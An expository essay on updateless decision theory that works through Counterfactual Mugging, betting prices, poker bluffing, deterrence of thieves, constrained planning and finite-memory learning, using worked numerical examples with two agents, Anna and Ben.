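The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a worry that the long run in merging theorems might be too long. Another QuantEcon simulation supports this worry. It draws 80 coins from the sceptic's prior and tosses each 2,000 times, after which the largest gap between the sceptic's and the optimist's probabilities for any future event still averages 0.30. Merging is slowest for coins that almost never land heads, because the optimist's prior gave such coins very little probability. The sceptic and the optimist would need far less evidence to agree on a choice that depends only on the next toss and isn't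 close.

### What an updateless agent pays for a bet

All of this carries over to updateless agents when their choices are branch-local, because their best plans prescribe what the posterior would recommend. Their betting prices make this easy to see. Suppose Anna is updateless and, after history o, can buy a ticket that pays 1 if H is true. If her plan is to buy it at price x, the purchase adds

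P(o and H) − P(o) · x

to the plan's ex ante value. This is positive exactly when x is below P(o and H)/P(o), which is the posterior probability of H. Both numbers in that fraction come from her prior, and neither changes when she observes something. Her history determines which pair of numbers is relevant.

With Anna's Beta(1, 1) prior and a ticket on the next toss, the figures are as follows.

| What Anna has seen | Branch weight | Prior probability of that history followed by heads | Highest price she will pay |
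|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Heads | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.67 |
| Tails | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0.33 |
| Heads, heads | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0.75 |
| One particular sequence of 1,000 tosses with 600 heads | 2.0 × 10<sup>−294</sup> | 1.2 × 10<sup>−294</sup> | 0.5998 |

The tiny weight in the last row has no effect on the price, since the price is a ratio.

An agent that never updates does not have to keep paying 0.50. Suppose Anna knows that she will be offered the ticket at 0.60 after the first toss. Buying regardless of how it lands has an ex ante value of −0.10, and never buying has a value of 0. Buying only if it lands heads is worth 1/3 − 0.30, or about 0.03, so that is her plan. Likewise, if she has just seen the winning lottery numbers and someone offers her the matching ticket for a dollar, she buys it. Her prior gave that ticket almost no chance of winning, but by the same prior, buying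 a ticket after seeing that it has won is a good plan.

Many Bayesians connect belief to betting by a principle that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives in a simple form: someone whose degree of belief in a proposition is a may pay up to $100 times a for a ticket that pays $100 if the proposition is true. Anyone who used this principle to infer Anna's beliefs from her prices would conclude that she had updated. They would also see her prices and Ben's converge, from 0.50 and 0.80 before the first toss to 0.5998 and 0.6020 after the thousandth, even if both were updateless.

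The calculation assumes that buying the ticket affects Anna only in the branch where she buys it. If what she would pay after heads also changed what someone gave her after tails, the purchase would add another term to the plan's value, multiplied by the weight of the tails branch. After dividing by the weight of the heads branch, her price would then depend on the ratio of the two weights.

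## Paying in one branch for a gain in another

When Anna bets on a coin, her choice is branch-local, and the price she will pay for a ticket depends only on her posterior. Vladimir Nesov's LessWrong post *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a choice that is not branch-local. Omega, a being that never lies and predicts people's decisions perfectly, tells Anna that it has just tossed a fair coin. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if she would have handed over $100 on tails. The coin landed tails, and Omega now asks for the $100.

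Nesov rules out the easy reasons for paying. Anna first hears of the game after the toss, so she couldn't have signed a contract with a third party beforehand that would cost her $1,000 if she refused Omega. Omega will never come back, so she can't earn a reputation by paying. Nesov also stipulates that the coin is deterministic, so even if other versions of Anna exist in parallel worlds, as some interpretations of quantum mechanics imply, practically none of them see heads and collect the prize.

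If Anna pays, she is $100 poorer and nothing else happens. An updating Anna therefore refuses. An updateless Anna compares the plan of paying on tails with the plan of refusing, using her prior. Refusing brings in nothing on either side of the coin. Paying has an ex ante value of

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

so she hands over the money.

### Why the sum no longer separates

The proof that the best plan matches Bayesian choice gave each branch a term of its own, with its own act. Here the plan prescribes only one act, π(T), for the history in which the coin lands tails and Omega asks for money. The plan's value is

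U(π) = P(T) · u(T, π(T)) + P(H) · u(H, π(T)).

The act Anna chooses on tails appears in both terms. She makes no decision on heads, but what she receives there depends on what she would do on tails.

The proof's other assumptions still hold, since Anna's plan doesn't affect how the coin lands, she forgets nothing, and she learns the result for certain. But the proof also assumes that a plan affects the payoff in a branch only through the act it prescribes there, and this assumption fails. In *Coherence of Distributed Decisions With Different Inputs Implies Conditioning*, a short derivation of the same equivalence, Wentworth describes this assumption as the absence of "Newcomblike shenanigans", after a well-known puzzle about a predictor. He adds that in such problems the function that gives the agent's act would appear in more than one place.

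We can see the effect by repeating the step in which the proof replaced one act and left the rest of the plan alone. If Anna replaces "pay" with "refuse", the value of her plan changes by

P(T) × $100 − P(H) × $10,000.

The umbrella case had only the first term, so the branch weight cancelled. Dividing by P(T) here leaves $100 − [P(H)/P(T)] × $10,000, which still contains the ratio of the two weights. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) remark in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that conditioning on one's observations is usually the best policy. It isn't the best policy for Anna here, because conditioning sets P(H) to zero, which removes the larger term.

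### When to pay

Let c be what Omega asks for on tails and b the prize on heads, both measured in utility. An updateless agent pays if

P(H) · b > P(T) · c,

or equivalently if P(H) is above c/(b + c). If we treat dollars as utility, Nesov's amounts put this threshold at 100/10,100, or 1/101, which is just under one per cent.

Anyone who believes that Omega's coin is fair is far above the threshold. But suppose Omega may have weighted the coin and does not reveal how. Anna assigns heads a prior probability of 0.5. Ben assigns it 0.005, because he starts out almost certain that beings like Omega use coins that land tails. Both are updateless and see the coin land tails.

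| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of heads | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Ex ante value of paying on tails | $4,950 | −$49.50 |
| Response to Omega | Pays | Refuses |
| Highest price for a ticket worth $1 on tails, before the toss | $0.50 | $0.995 |
| Highest price for the same ticket, after seeing tails | $1 | $1 |

Suppose Omega now shows Anna and Ben a film of the toss, lets them examine the coin where it fell, and produces a thousand honest witnesses. Neither Anna nor Ben changes their response, because both had planned for the case in which the coin landed tails, and the evidence only confirms that they are in that case. They agree about how the coin fell and would accept and refuse the same bets on it, but they still treat Omega differently.

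When choices are branch-local, well-informed agents can still disagree about near-ties, but Anna and Ben's disagreement is large. Anna's plan loses $49.50 by Ben's prior, and Ben's plan gives up $4,950 by Anna's. Further evidence about the toss will not shrink either figure.

The probability of meeting Omega does not matter. If both of them thought there was only one chance in a billion that such a being existed, that number would multiply both the prize and the payment, and so cancel. Omega also does not have to be infallible. If it predicts correctly with probability r, whether the agent would pay or refuse, the left side of the rule becomes P(H) · (2r − 1) · b, because an agent that refuses will sometimes receive the prize by mistake. With a fair coin and Nesov's amounts, Anna should pay as long as r is above 0.505.

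### A threshold, with room on both sides

Most changes to an agent's prior would not change its response. Anna would pay Omega for a chance of $10,000 whether her prior probability for heads were 0.9 or 0.02. Whether she pays depends on which side of a threshold that probability falls, and the threshold depends on the amounts of money at stake.

| Omega asks for | Prize on heads | Lowest prior probability of heads at which paying breaks even |
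|---|---|---|
| $100 | $10,000 | 0.0099 |
| $100 | $1,000 | 0.091 |
| $100 | $200 | 0.333 |
| $100 | $101 | 0.4975 |
| $100 | $50 | 0.667 |

With a prize of $101, two updateless agents with similar priors can choose differently. One that gives heads a probability of 0.5 values paying at 50 cents and pays, while one that gives it 0.49 values paying at −$1.51 and refuses. Both would pay with the original prize. The large prize also helps keep paying worthwhile in Nesov's example if a dollar is worth a little less to someone who has just won a lot of them, as it usually is. With a prize of $101, even a slight drop in the value of a dollar could make paying a bad choice.

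*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (MBlume, 2009) describes a bet with equal stakes. Omega looks at a marble in an urn. If it is red, Omega may give the agent 1,000 units of utility, and if it is blue, Omega asks for 1,000. An agent that gives each colour a probability of one half is indifferent, but any difference between the two probabilities decides its choice. MBlume then supposes that the agent has investigated the marble for years, that its opinion has wavered, and that Omega can show it the record of a prediction market on the colour. Several probabilities could therefore go into the calculation, and an updateless agent uses those from its prior. One commenter noted that looking into the urn after Omega has announced the colour doesn't count.

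An updateless agent also has to use its prior to weigh Omega against other beings it might have met instead. A commenter on Nesov's post invented "No-mega", which gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega and nothing to people who would have paid. The commenter imagined a box that releases No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. Another commenter objected that once Omega has appeared, the chance that Omega exists is about 1, so No-mega can be ignored. An updating agent can reason like this, but an updateless agent gives No-mega the same weight after Omega appears as before. One participant calculated that, if the prize is ten times the payment, paying is the better policy when p is below 9/29. With Nesov's amounts the limit is 99/299, or about 0.33. The probability of meeting Omega no longer cancels here, because an agent that would pay Omega misses No-mega's $10,000 in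 worlds where Omega never appears.

An ordinary person's inferences can also link the branches. In a card game that *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes as equivalent to the counterfactual mugging, Alice receives a card that is either high or low and may show it to Bob. She does better the less likely he thinks it is that her card is high. When the card is low, she would like to show it. But if her policy is to show low cards, Bob will infer that a card she doesn't show is high.

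Suppose Alice loses $100 if Bob is certain that her card is high, $25 if he thinks the chances are even, and nothing if he is certain that it is low. If she always hides her card, and Bob thinks half the cards are high, she loses $25 whatever she holds. If she shows low cards, she saves $25 when her card is low and loses an extra $75 when it is high. So c is 25, b is 75, and she should hide a low card if her prior probability for a high one was above one quarter. If she had thought that only one card in ten was high, she would show a low card, though in both cases she is certain that the card is low.

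### A rate of exchange between branches

Omega in effect offers a trade in which the agent gives up a dollar on tails for every hundred dollars it receives on heads. An updateless agent accepts if the trade is good at its own exchange rate, which is the ratio of its weight on heads to its weight on tails. Anna's weights are equal, so she would give up as much as a dollar on tails for each dollar on heads, and would pay up to $10,000 for the prize. Ben's weights are 0.005 on heads and 0.995 on tails, so he would give up only about half a cent on tails for each dollar on heads, and would pay at most $50.25.

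Anna and Ben give the branches different weights, but this made no difference at the bus stop because neither could pay in one branch for a gain in another. Omega makes that trade possible, so their weights can now affect what they choose.

Economists derive rates like this from efficiency. A plan is efficient, or *Pareto optimal*, if no other plan does better in one world without doing worse in another. Wentworth uses the standard result that an efficient agent's choices maximise a weighted sum of what it achieves in the different worlds. He points out that the weights look like probabilities if we scale them to add up to 1, and like prices if we set the weight of money to 1 instead.

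In *Complete Class*, Demski gives a geometric proof for finitely many worlds and acts. With two worlds, each plan can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its payoffs in them. An agent that can randomise between plans can also reach any point between them, so the attainable points form a convex region. An efficient plan lies on the region's outer edge, and we can draw a straight line through it with no attainable point beyond the line. The slope of the line gives the two weights.

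Demski's example has three acts, worth (2, 2), (1, 10) and (10, 1) in the two worlds. Neither of the last two beats the first in both worlds, yet no prior would make an agent choose the first. Tossing a coin between the other two has an expected value of 5.5 in each world, compared with 2 for the first.

For the same reason, an agent needs a single rate for trading money between branches. Suppose it agrees to pay $100 on tails in return for $150 on heads, and also agrees, on the same toss, to pay $200 on heads in return for $80 on tails. The first deal makes sense only if the agent gives heads a weight of at least 0.4, and the second only if that weight is below about 0.29. Together, the deals lose the agent $20 on tails and $50 on heads. An agent that applied one prior to both offers would have turned down at least one of them.

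But efficiency does not determine what the rate should be. In Nesov's problem, an agent that pays loses $100 on tails and gains $10,000 on heads, while one that refuses gains and loses nothing. Neither plan beats the other in both worlds, so both are efficient. Paying is best if the weight on heads is above 1/101, and refusing is best if it is below that, including at zero. Anna and Ben each have a consistent rate, and neither would do better in every world by switching to the other's.

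A commenter on Demski's post, cousin_it, reached the same limit while working on how to merge two agents with different utility functions. If the merged agent is efficient, it must act as though it maximised aU + bV for some numbers a and b, but he found that the theory "sheds no light on choosing a and b". Another commenter pointed out that an agent might not have used weights to decide. Two parties can reach an efficient outcome by bargaining, and we can then find weights that would have produced it. Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) develops a similar version of updateless choice, in which hypotheses bargain instead of being summed with weights from the prior. The updateless agent defined here does use weights, and it has to get them from its prior.

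### Probabilities as degrees of caring

If the weights act as prices, it is natural to ask whether they have to be beliefs. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Wei Dai considers four accounts of the weights that an agent gives to possible worlds:

- Only one world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one it is.
- All possible worlds are real, and the weights are beliefs about which one the agent is in.
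- Worlds can be real to different degrees, and the weights measure how real each one is.
- All possible worlds are real, and the weights measure how much the agent cares about each one.

Dai worries that the weights seem arbitrary on all four accounts. A prior is supposed to represent an agent's state before it has learned anything, yet any particular prior contains information that must have come from somewhere. One popular proposal gives more weight to worlds that a short computer program can generate. But a program's length depends on the programming language, and an agent that knows nothing has no reason to favour one language over another. Dai leans towards the fourth account because arbitrary weights are easiest to accept there, since we do not usually expect people to justify what they ultimately care about.

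No choice that Anna or Ben makes could show which account is right, because their plans depend only on the product of weight and utility. Someone who thought heads and tails equally likely, but cared 199 times less about each dollar in the heads world, would refuse Omega just as Ben does and pay the same prices for tickets on the toss. The accounts differ on what kind of disagreement Anna and Ben have. If the weights are beliefs about the coin, one of them may have started with a worse estimate. If the weights measure caring, they disagree as two people do about how much to give to distant strangers, and we would not expect a film of the toss to settle that.

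Philosophers of physics had already proposed something similar. On the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a measurement occurs in some branch of the universe, so it is unclear what it means for one outcome to be more probable than another. *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse* (Greaves 2003) proposes that the probabilities in decision theory can be the degrees to which a rational agent cares about each of its future branches. The agent doesn't need to be uncertain, since it knows that all of these branches will exist.

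In Greaves's case, the agent's future selves are all real, and Greaves thinks the agent should weight them by a physical quantity, the squared amplitude of each branch. Nesov's case has neither feature. The coin is deterministic, so virtually nobody ever sees heads. If Anna pays out of care, it is for a version of herself who doesn't exist, unless she also accepts Dai's much larger assumption that all possible worlds are real. And no physical quantity determines how much she should care.

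David Matolcsi extends the idea to everyday decisions. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, he describes carrying an umbrella as helping the versions of himself in worlds where it rains and inconveniencing the versions in worlds where it stays dry, so he needs a way to weigh them against each other. In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, he treats these weights as part of his values, and says that working out his prior does not feel very different from working out his morals. He finds favouring the most dramatic worlds about as compelling as favouring the mathematically simplest ones. He still acts mostly as though the world runs on simple laws, partly because he thinks someone with his observations has little influence over the dramatic worlds.

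One objection is that this licenses wishful thinking. A commenter asked Dai why, if no set of weights is the correct one, he shouldn't care only about worlds in which everything turns out as he would like. Dai answered that people don't care that way, just as they don't decide to assign infinite utility to everything. He asked whether the commenter would put all his money into lottery tickets if convinced that all possible worlds were real. If not, the commenter already cared more about some worlds than others. The commenter conceded that the point was good.

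Dai's answer explains why people won't adopt convenient weights, but it doesn't show that doing so would be a mistake. *PSA*, a short survey of the debate, calls the caring account "a bit unmotivated", since intuitively our probabilities shouldn't depend entirely on our preferences. Matolcsi partly shares this intuition. If a friend put the chance that Bigfoot was in the next room at 50 per cent, he would not treat it as a matter of taste, like a preference for vanilla ice cream.

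The previous sections' conclusions about when evidence makes agents act alike do not depend on the caring account. The threshold in Nesov's problem follows from the rule for comparing plans, whatever the weights represent.

### The world that did not happen

By the time Omega asks for money, Anna knows that the coin landed tails, so no one will ever receive the $10,000. Nesov says that from this position it "seems absurd" to give up the $100. A commenter on his post objected similarly that Omega has already tossed the coin and the agent has lost, so paying now can't improve its chances of winning.

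The usual reply is to consider the choice from before the toss. Another commenter suggested imagining that Omega had instead come to say that it would have given you $10,000, but had predicted that you would refuse to pay on tails. You would then wish you were the sort of person who pays. Before you know which visit you will get, being that sort of person is worth $4,950 in expectation. Someone who wants to be the sort of person who does X in situation Y has to do X when Y happens.

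Both sides agree that the coin landed tails. Anna knows this too, as her willingness to pay $1 for the tails ticket shows, even though she still gives heads a weight of 0.5. The two sides disagree about whether a branch that she knows did not occur should still count. The objector sides with consequentialism and the defender of paying with dynamic consistency, and an agent can't satisfy both in the counterfactual mugging.

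One of Nesov's commenters gave a more familiar version, which may make paying seem less strange. A sweepstakes company arrives at your house with two $100 tickets left, one of which will win $10,000. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Several people thought you would owe Bob the $100, and one pointed out that the ticket had been worth $5,000 when he bought it. Others doubted the comparison. You will go on living next door to Bob, so repaying him is partly an investment in the friendship, and you may want him to do the same again. It is also unclear whether Bob would have kept the winnings if you were someone who wouldn't have repaid him. If he wouldn't have, the two branches are not linked.

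The ex ante reply needs a prior that already covered the situation. Nesov's Anna had never heard of the game before the toss, so she had never considered the deal and found it attractive. *Embedded Agency* says more generally that updateless decision theory makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. An ideal Bayesian prior meets this condition by definition, because it assigns a probability to every world, including those with an Omega. The condition is much harder for a person to meet.

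The reply holds even if the coin had no real chance of landing heads. Nesov's coin was always going to land tails, and the 0.5 reflects only what Anna did not know. The reply supports whichever plan looked best by the agent's own prior, so it does not show that everyone should pay. By Ben's prior, paying has an expected loss of $49.50 before the toss, so he should keep his $100. Whether an agent ought to go on honouring its prior is a separate question.

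## Other ways in which branches become linked

Thieves, card players, spending limits and poor memory can link branches, as Omega does. Each violates a different assumption of the proof that the best plan matches Bayesian choice, and in each case what an updateless agent does still depends on some prior probability.

### Retaliating against a thief

In the forum's entry *Updateless Decision Theory*, Alice threatens to hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her, and he then steals something small. Standard game theory recommends letting it go, because following through would now only leave her worse off. Yet Bob would not have stolen from someone he expected to follow through. If Alice would retaliate and Bob therefore doesn't steal, the two are in a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither can do better by changing strategy alone. Game theorists usually discard this equilibrium because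 they also require *subgame perfection*, meaning that a strategy must remain the best one from every point in the game onwards, including points that play never reaches. According to the entry, updateless decision theory drops that requirement, and Alice should follow through if Bob is unlikely to steal from people who do.

How unlikely depends on the costs. Suppose a theft from Anna's shop costs her 100, and retaliating costs her another 300. Would-be thieves can tell from her character whether she would retaliate. If she would, a share r of them stay away and the remaining 1 − r steal anyway. She is closing the shop tomorrow and nobody will hear what she did, so retaliating can't protect her in future.

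If Anna would let a theft go, every would-be thief steals and costs her 100. If she would retaliate, only the undeterrable ones steal, and each costs her 400. Retaliation is the better policy if 400(1 − r) is less than 100, or equivalently if r is above 0.75. Anna's prior puts r at 0.8, so she expects to lose 80 per would-be thief by retaliating and 100 by letting thefts go. Ben, who keeps a similar shop, puts r at 0.7 and expects to lose 120 by retaliating, so he plans to let thefts go.

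The same man now robs both shops. He stole from Anna even though he could tell she would retaliate, so she and Ben both know that no threat would have stopped him. Anna retaliates, while Ben lets him go. If Anna updated, she would let him go too, since retaliating costs 300 and recovers nothing, but thieves would also have foreseen that.

The proof took the weight of each branch as fixed. Here, the act Anna plans for the branch with a theft changes how likely that branch is. Given a would-be thief, its weight is 1 if she would let the theft go and 0.2 if she would retaliate. The rest of the calculation is the same as for Omega. Planning to retaliate loses her 300 if the thief is undeterrable and gains her 100 if he is not, so the plan is good if r is above 300/(100 + 300). The number of would-be thieves who pass her shop cancels out.

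Anna can't excuse a man she knows to be undeterrable, because the theft is her only sign that he is, and a plan that excused everyone who steals from her would deter nobody. If undeterrable thieves bore some mark that others couldn't fake, the best plan would be to excuse those with the mark and threaten everyone else. Anna would then expect to lose 20 per would-be thief and Ben 30, and both would let a marked man go.

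### Bluffing with a card you have seen

A poker player's opponent responds to her plan but cannot see which branch they are in. So, as with Omega, what she plans to do in one branch affects her payoff in another.

Ferguson and Ferguson's *The Endgame in Poker* analyses a game with a single card. Anna and her opponent, Carl, each put 1 into the pot. Anna draws a card that wins with probability P, and only she sees it. She can check or bet another 1. If she checks, she takes the pot of 2 if her card wins, and Carl takes it otherwise. If she bets, Carl can fold, which gives her the pot, or call by adding 1. Anna always bets with a winning card, so she only has to decide how often to bluff with a losing one.

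When Carl calls, he risks 1 to win 3, so calling pays if more than a quarter of Anna's bets are bluffs. Her best plan keeps the share at exactly a quarter, or one bluff for every three honest bets. If half the cards win, she should bluff with one losing card in three. If only a quarter win, losing cards are three times as common as winning ones, and she should bluff with one in nine. For an initial stake of a and a bet of b, the best bluffing rate is

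[b / (2a + b)] × [P / (1 − P)],

as long as P is low enough for Carl to consider calling, which here means below 3/4.

When P is one half, Anna earns nothing on average if she never bluffs, because Carl folds whenever she bets. She also earns nothing on average if she always bluffs, because he always calls. If she bluffs with a third of her losing cards, she earns an average of 1/3 per hand, whether he calls or folds.

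Anna can see her card, so when she holds a losing one, her posterior probability of having a winning card is zero. P still matters because Carl can't see the card, and his response to a bet depends on how she plays both winning and losing cards. Because she sometimes bluffs with a losing card, he has a reason to call her bets, and she wins more when he calls while she holds a winning card.

The link would disappear if Carl's habits didn't depend on Anna's plan. Whatever the value of P, she should then bluff every time if he folded to more than a third of bets, and never if he folded to fewer. In equilibrium he folds to exactly a third, so an updating Anna with a losing card expects the same from bluffing as from checking. She can bluff at the equilibrium rate, but her posterior gives her no reason to prefer bluffing one time in three to one time in nine.

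So far Anna and Carl have shared a single value of P. Ferguson and Ferguson say that in real poker this probability is so complicated to work out that it would be surprising if both players arrived at the same figure. Suppose Anna puts it at 1/2 and Carl at 1/4, and he can tell how often she bluffs. If she bluffs with a third of her losing cards, Carl thinks that half her bets are bluffs, so he always calls and she expects to earn 1/3 per hand. If she instead bluffs with slightly more than one in nine of her losing cards, Carl still calls, and her expected earnings rise to about 0.44. Ben, who thinks that one card in ten wins, would rather Carl folded, so he would bluff with slightly less than one in nine. Carl's prior therefore sets the bluffing rate at almost exactly one in nine, and Anna's and Ben's own priors determine only whether they go slightly above or below it.

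The same distinction matters to anyone who has to persuade someone with a different prior. In an example from *Slow persuasion* (2019), a planner gives a hypothesis a prior probability of 1/2 and the public gives it 1/5. The public will act once its probability reaches 1/3, by which time the same evidence has raised the planner's to 2/3. A planner who forgot the difference might stop supplying evidence when the planner's probability reached 1/3 and the public's was still 1/9.

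### Why part of a game cannot be solved alone

This kind of link is a practical problem for computer scientists who write game-playing programs. In chess, a program can choose a move by looking only at the current position and what could follow from it. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) shows with a simple example that this doesn't work when players have hidden information.

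In their game, a seller sees how a fair coin has landed and either sells it or plays on. Selling earns her $0.50 if the coin landed heads and costs her $0.50 if it landed tails. If she plays on, a second player guesses how it landed, and she loses $1 if he is right and wins $1 if he is wrong. His best strategy is to guess heads 25 per cent of the time. She then does as well on average by playing on as by selling, whichever way the coin landed, and her overall average is zero. If he always guessed heads, she would sell after heads, play on after tails, and average $0.75.

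Swapping the two selling prices changes his best strategy to guessing heads 75 per cent of the time. He guesses only when she has not sold the coin, so the changed payoffs are all in branches that he knows did not occur.

A program could instead take the seller's strategy as given and update. In one of Brown and Sandholm's illustrations, a rough solution of the whole game has the seller play on three quarters of the time when the coin lands heads and half the time when it lands tails. When she plays on, the posterior probability of heads is therefore 0.6, and the best response is to guess heads every time. She can exploit this by playing on only with tails. Brown and Sandholm call the method "unsafe". Their safe methods include in the calculation an option for the seller to decline to enter the guessing stage and take what she could have earned against the guesser's old strategy. A solution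 found this way leaves the guesser no easier to exploit than before. These techniques were a key part of Libratus, the first program to beat top human players at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em.

Even a correct posterior may not be enough to choose a good strategy. In *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) describe a game in which two players each secretly choose heads or tails. The first player wins 1 from the second if both choose heads, 2 if both choose tails, and nothing otherwise. In equilibrium, each player chooses heads two thirds of the time. If the first player correctly believes that the second is doing this, then heads, tails and any mixture of them have the same expected value for her. But if she always chooses heads, the second player can switch to tails and leave her with nothing.

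With a link of this kind, the best choice in one branch depends on what happens in other branches, but not always on how much weight the prior gives them. In the game with the seller, guessing heads 25 per cent of the time is best for any prior probability of heads strictly between 0 and 1, because that rate removes the seller's advantage after both heads and tails. Anna's bluffing rate does depend on P, because she has to balance bluffs against winning hands, and P determines how common each is.

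### One limit for several branches

Another premise of the proof was that an agent can combine any act in one branch with any act in another. A limit shared by the branches prevents this. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, discuss an example that Haviv published in 1996. With probability 1/2, an agent enters a dead end, where it earns nothing and spends 20 per cent of its time in bad states. Otherwise it chooses between a modest option that pays $10 a step and a lucrative one that pays $20 a step but puts it in bad states 10 per cent of the time. The expected share of time in bad states, calculated at the start, must not exceed 12.5 per cent. The modest option keeps the plan within this limit.

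If the agent plans to take the lucrative option, the expected share of time in bad states is half of 20 per cent plus half of 10 per cent, or 15 per cent. This exceeds the 12.5 per cent limit, so the agent has to plan on the modest option. If it then avoids the dead end and reaches the choice, the lucrative option would involve bad states only 10 per cent of the time, which is within the limit. The agent still has to turn it down, because the dead end counts towards the expected share even though it did not occur.

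How much it uses depends on its prior probability, w. The share of bad states that the plan can permit at the choice is

(0.125 − 0.2w) / (1 − w),

which is 5 per cent when w is 1/2 and 10 per cent when w is 1/4. An agent can therefore plan on the lucrative option only if w is at most 1/4. If Anna puts w at 0.5 and Ben puts it at 0.2, she takes $10 a step and he takes $20, though both know that they have escaped the dead end.

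Chong and colleagues show that the original plan is still optimal when the agent chooses, if we replace the original limit with what is left of it. They also note that a limit works like a penalty on bad states. For a given penalty, the agent could decide what to do in each branch separately. But the penalty has to keep the whole plan within the limit, so its size depends on the branch weights. The choice in every branch therefore depends on the prior.

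A limit on overall risk can also permit too much risk in unlikely branches. In another of their examples, someone wants to keep the overall chance of going broke before retirement below 30 per cent, and must decide whether to squander the money if they win the lottery. When the chance of winning is below one in eleven, the best plan is to squander the winnings, because going broke in such an improbable branch adds little to the overall chance. Someone who actually won would have good reason to regret setting the limit that way.

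Haviv concluded that this form of limit was flawed. Chong and colleagues quote a principle from Shapiro, who works on planning under risk, that decisions should not depend on scenarios we already know cannot happen. They recommend limiting only what the agent controls. If separate limits applied to the modest and lucrative options and none to the dead end, any agent that reached the choice would take the lucrative option, whatever its w. This seems right for someone worried about their own retirement, but it would not suit a regulator who has to cap the average emissions of a thousand factories, because one factory's excess has to come out of another's allowance.

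The problem extends beyond Haviv's example. In an ordinary sequential decision problem where the agent can observe the current state, a single policy is optimal for every starting state. Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, explain that this fails once there are limits on expected totals. The best policy for one probability distribution over starting states may not be best for another, so an engineer who changes the distribution has to solve the problem again.

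### One memory for several branches

Forgetting has a similar effect, because the agent has to follow the same instruction in every history it can no longer tell apart. Suppose Anna watches the bus stop every morning but remembers only what is written on a note on her fridge, which reads either "good line" or "bad line". She may change the note after each morning. Eventually someone asks her which kind of line it is.

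Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, worked out how well anyone can do in this position. If the two hypotheses have prior probabilities π<sub>0</sub> and π<sub>1</sub>, and the agent has m memory states, the lowest long-run probability of error that it can approach is

[2(π<sub>0</sub>π<sub>1</sub>γ<sup>m−1</sup>)<sup>1/2</sup> − 1] / (γ<sup>m−1</sup> − 1).

Here γ is the largest likelihood ratio an observation can have divided by the smallest, and it measures how informative the observations are. At the bus stop these ratios are 6 and 4/9, so γ is 13.5. Anna's note gives her two memory states and her prior is one half, so her probability of error can't fall below about 21 per cent, however many mornings she watches. For Ben, who starts 90 per cent confident that the line is well run, the minimum is 9.6 per cent, barely better than the 10 per cent he could achieve without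 looking.

The formula holds only if the prior odds are no more extreme than γ<sup>m−1</sup> to one. If they are more extreme, the best rule is to ignore the evidence. A neighbour who starts out 95 per cent confident (odds of 19 to 1) and has only a note on the fridge should answer "good line" for ever, even if nearly every bus is late. With ordinary memory, she would soon change her answer. Even five memory states would bring Anna's lowest error down to about 0.5 per cent.

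This dependence on the prior comes from lost evidence. Updating agents have it too, since they can condition only on the note. Wilson (2003), in *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing*, studies an agent whose signals stop at a time it can't foresee, and which must then act on its current memory state. In her model, the agent has no later incentive to abandon the rule that was best in advance. Yet even after endless signals, its chance of choosing correctly stays below 1.

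Wilson also shows how two such agents can reach different beliefs from the same evidence. Suppose each has four memory states, numbered from most confident in "low" to most confident in "high", and an agent following the best rule rarely leaves either extreme. One agent starts in state 2 and the other in state 3, and both receive a low signal followed by two high ones. The first drops to state 1 and probably stays there, while the second drops to state 2 and then climbs to state 4. Wilson assumes that both hypotheses start out equally likely, so the agents differ only in their starting memory state, which has the effect here that a prior has elsewhere.

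An agent that forgets its earlier choices can also follow a plan in which each act is best given the others, even though another plan would be better. Suppose Anna hides a spare key under the doormat or a flowerpot in the morning, and by evening has forgotten which. She has time to look in only one place. The flowerpot is safer, so hiding the key and looking for it there is worth 10, while using the doormat both times is worth 8. If she plans to use the doormat, changing only where she hides the key or only where she looks would lock her out, so neither act is a mistake given the other. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) calls such a strategy an equilibrium, meaning that at each point the player does what is best if her choices elsewhere stay the same. The best advance plan is always an equilibrium, but there can be worse equilibria too. An updateless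 Anna compares whole plans and chooses the flowerpot.

### When a plan's value is not a sum

In all these cases the agent ranks plans by expected utility. Suppose instead that Anna values a plan at its average payoff minus its variance. A coin lands heads with probability w. She receives 10 if it lands heads, and can choose either 10 or 12 if it lands tails. Choosing 12 raises her average payoff but adds variance, so she plans on it only if w is below 1/2. If her prior puts w at 0.6, she will take 10 instead of 12 even after seeing the coin land tails.

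Few people would defend that rule, but economists take a related one seriously. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, consider an urn with 120 balls, 40 black and 80 that are red or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on black than on red, and would also rather bet on "red or yellow" than on "black or yellow". In both cases they choose the bet whose chances they know. One way to model this is to give the agent a range of priors and have it judge each bet by the prior under which that bet does worst. In Hanany and Klibanoff's example, the probability of red ranges from 1/4 to 5/12.

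Before the agent bets, someone draws a ball and announces whether it is yellow. If it isn't, the agent chooses between black and red. The table gives the worst-case probability of winning for each bet, first with the original priors and then after updating each prior on "not yellow".

| Bet | Before the announcement | After hearing "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Red | 0.25 | 0.43 |
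| Black or yellow | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Red or yellow | 0.67 | 0.43 |

If yellow pays nothing, the best plan is to bet on black when the ball isn't yellow. If yellow pays a prize, the best plan is to bet on red instead. Once the agent hears "not yellow", the two problems offer the same choice, and an agent that updates all its priors bets on black in both. An agent that follows its plan bets on red in the second problem because of a prize it now knows it can't win. That choice still depends on the upper end of the agent's prior range for the probability of red. The plan is to bet on red if that figure is above 1/3, because a higher figure makes "black or yellow" look riskier.

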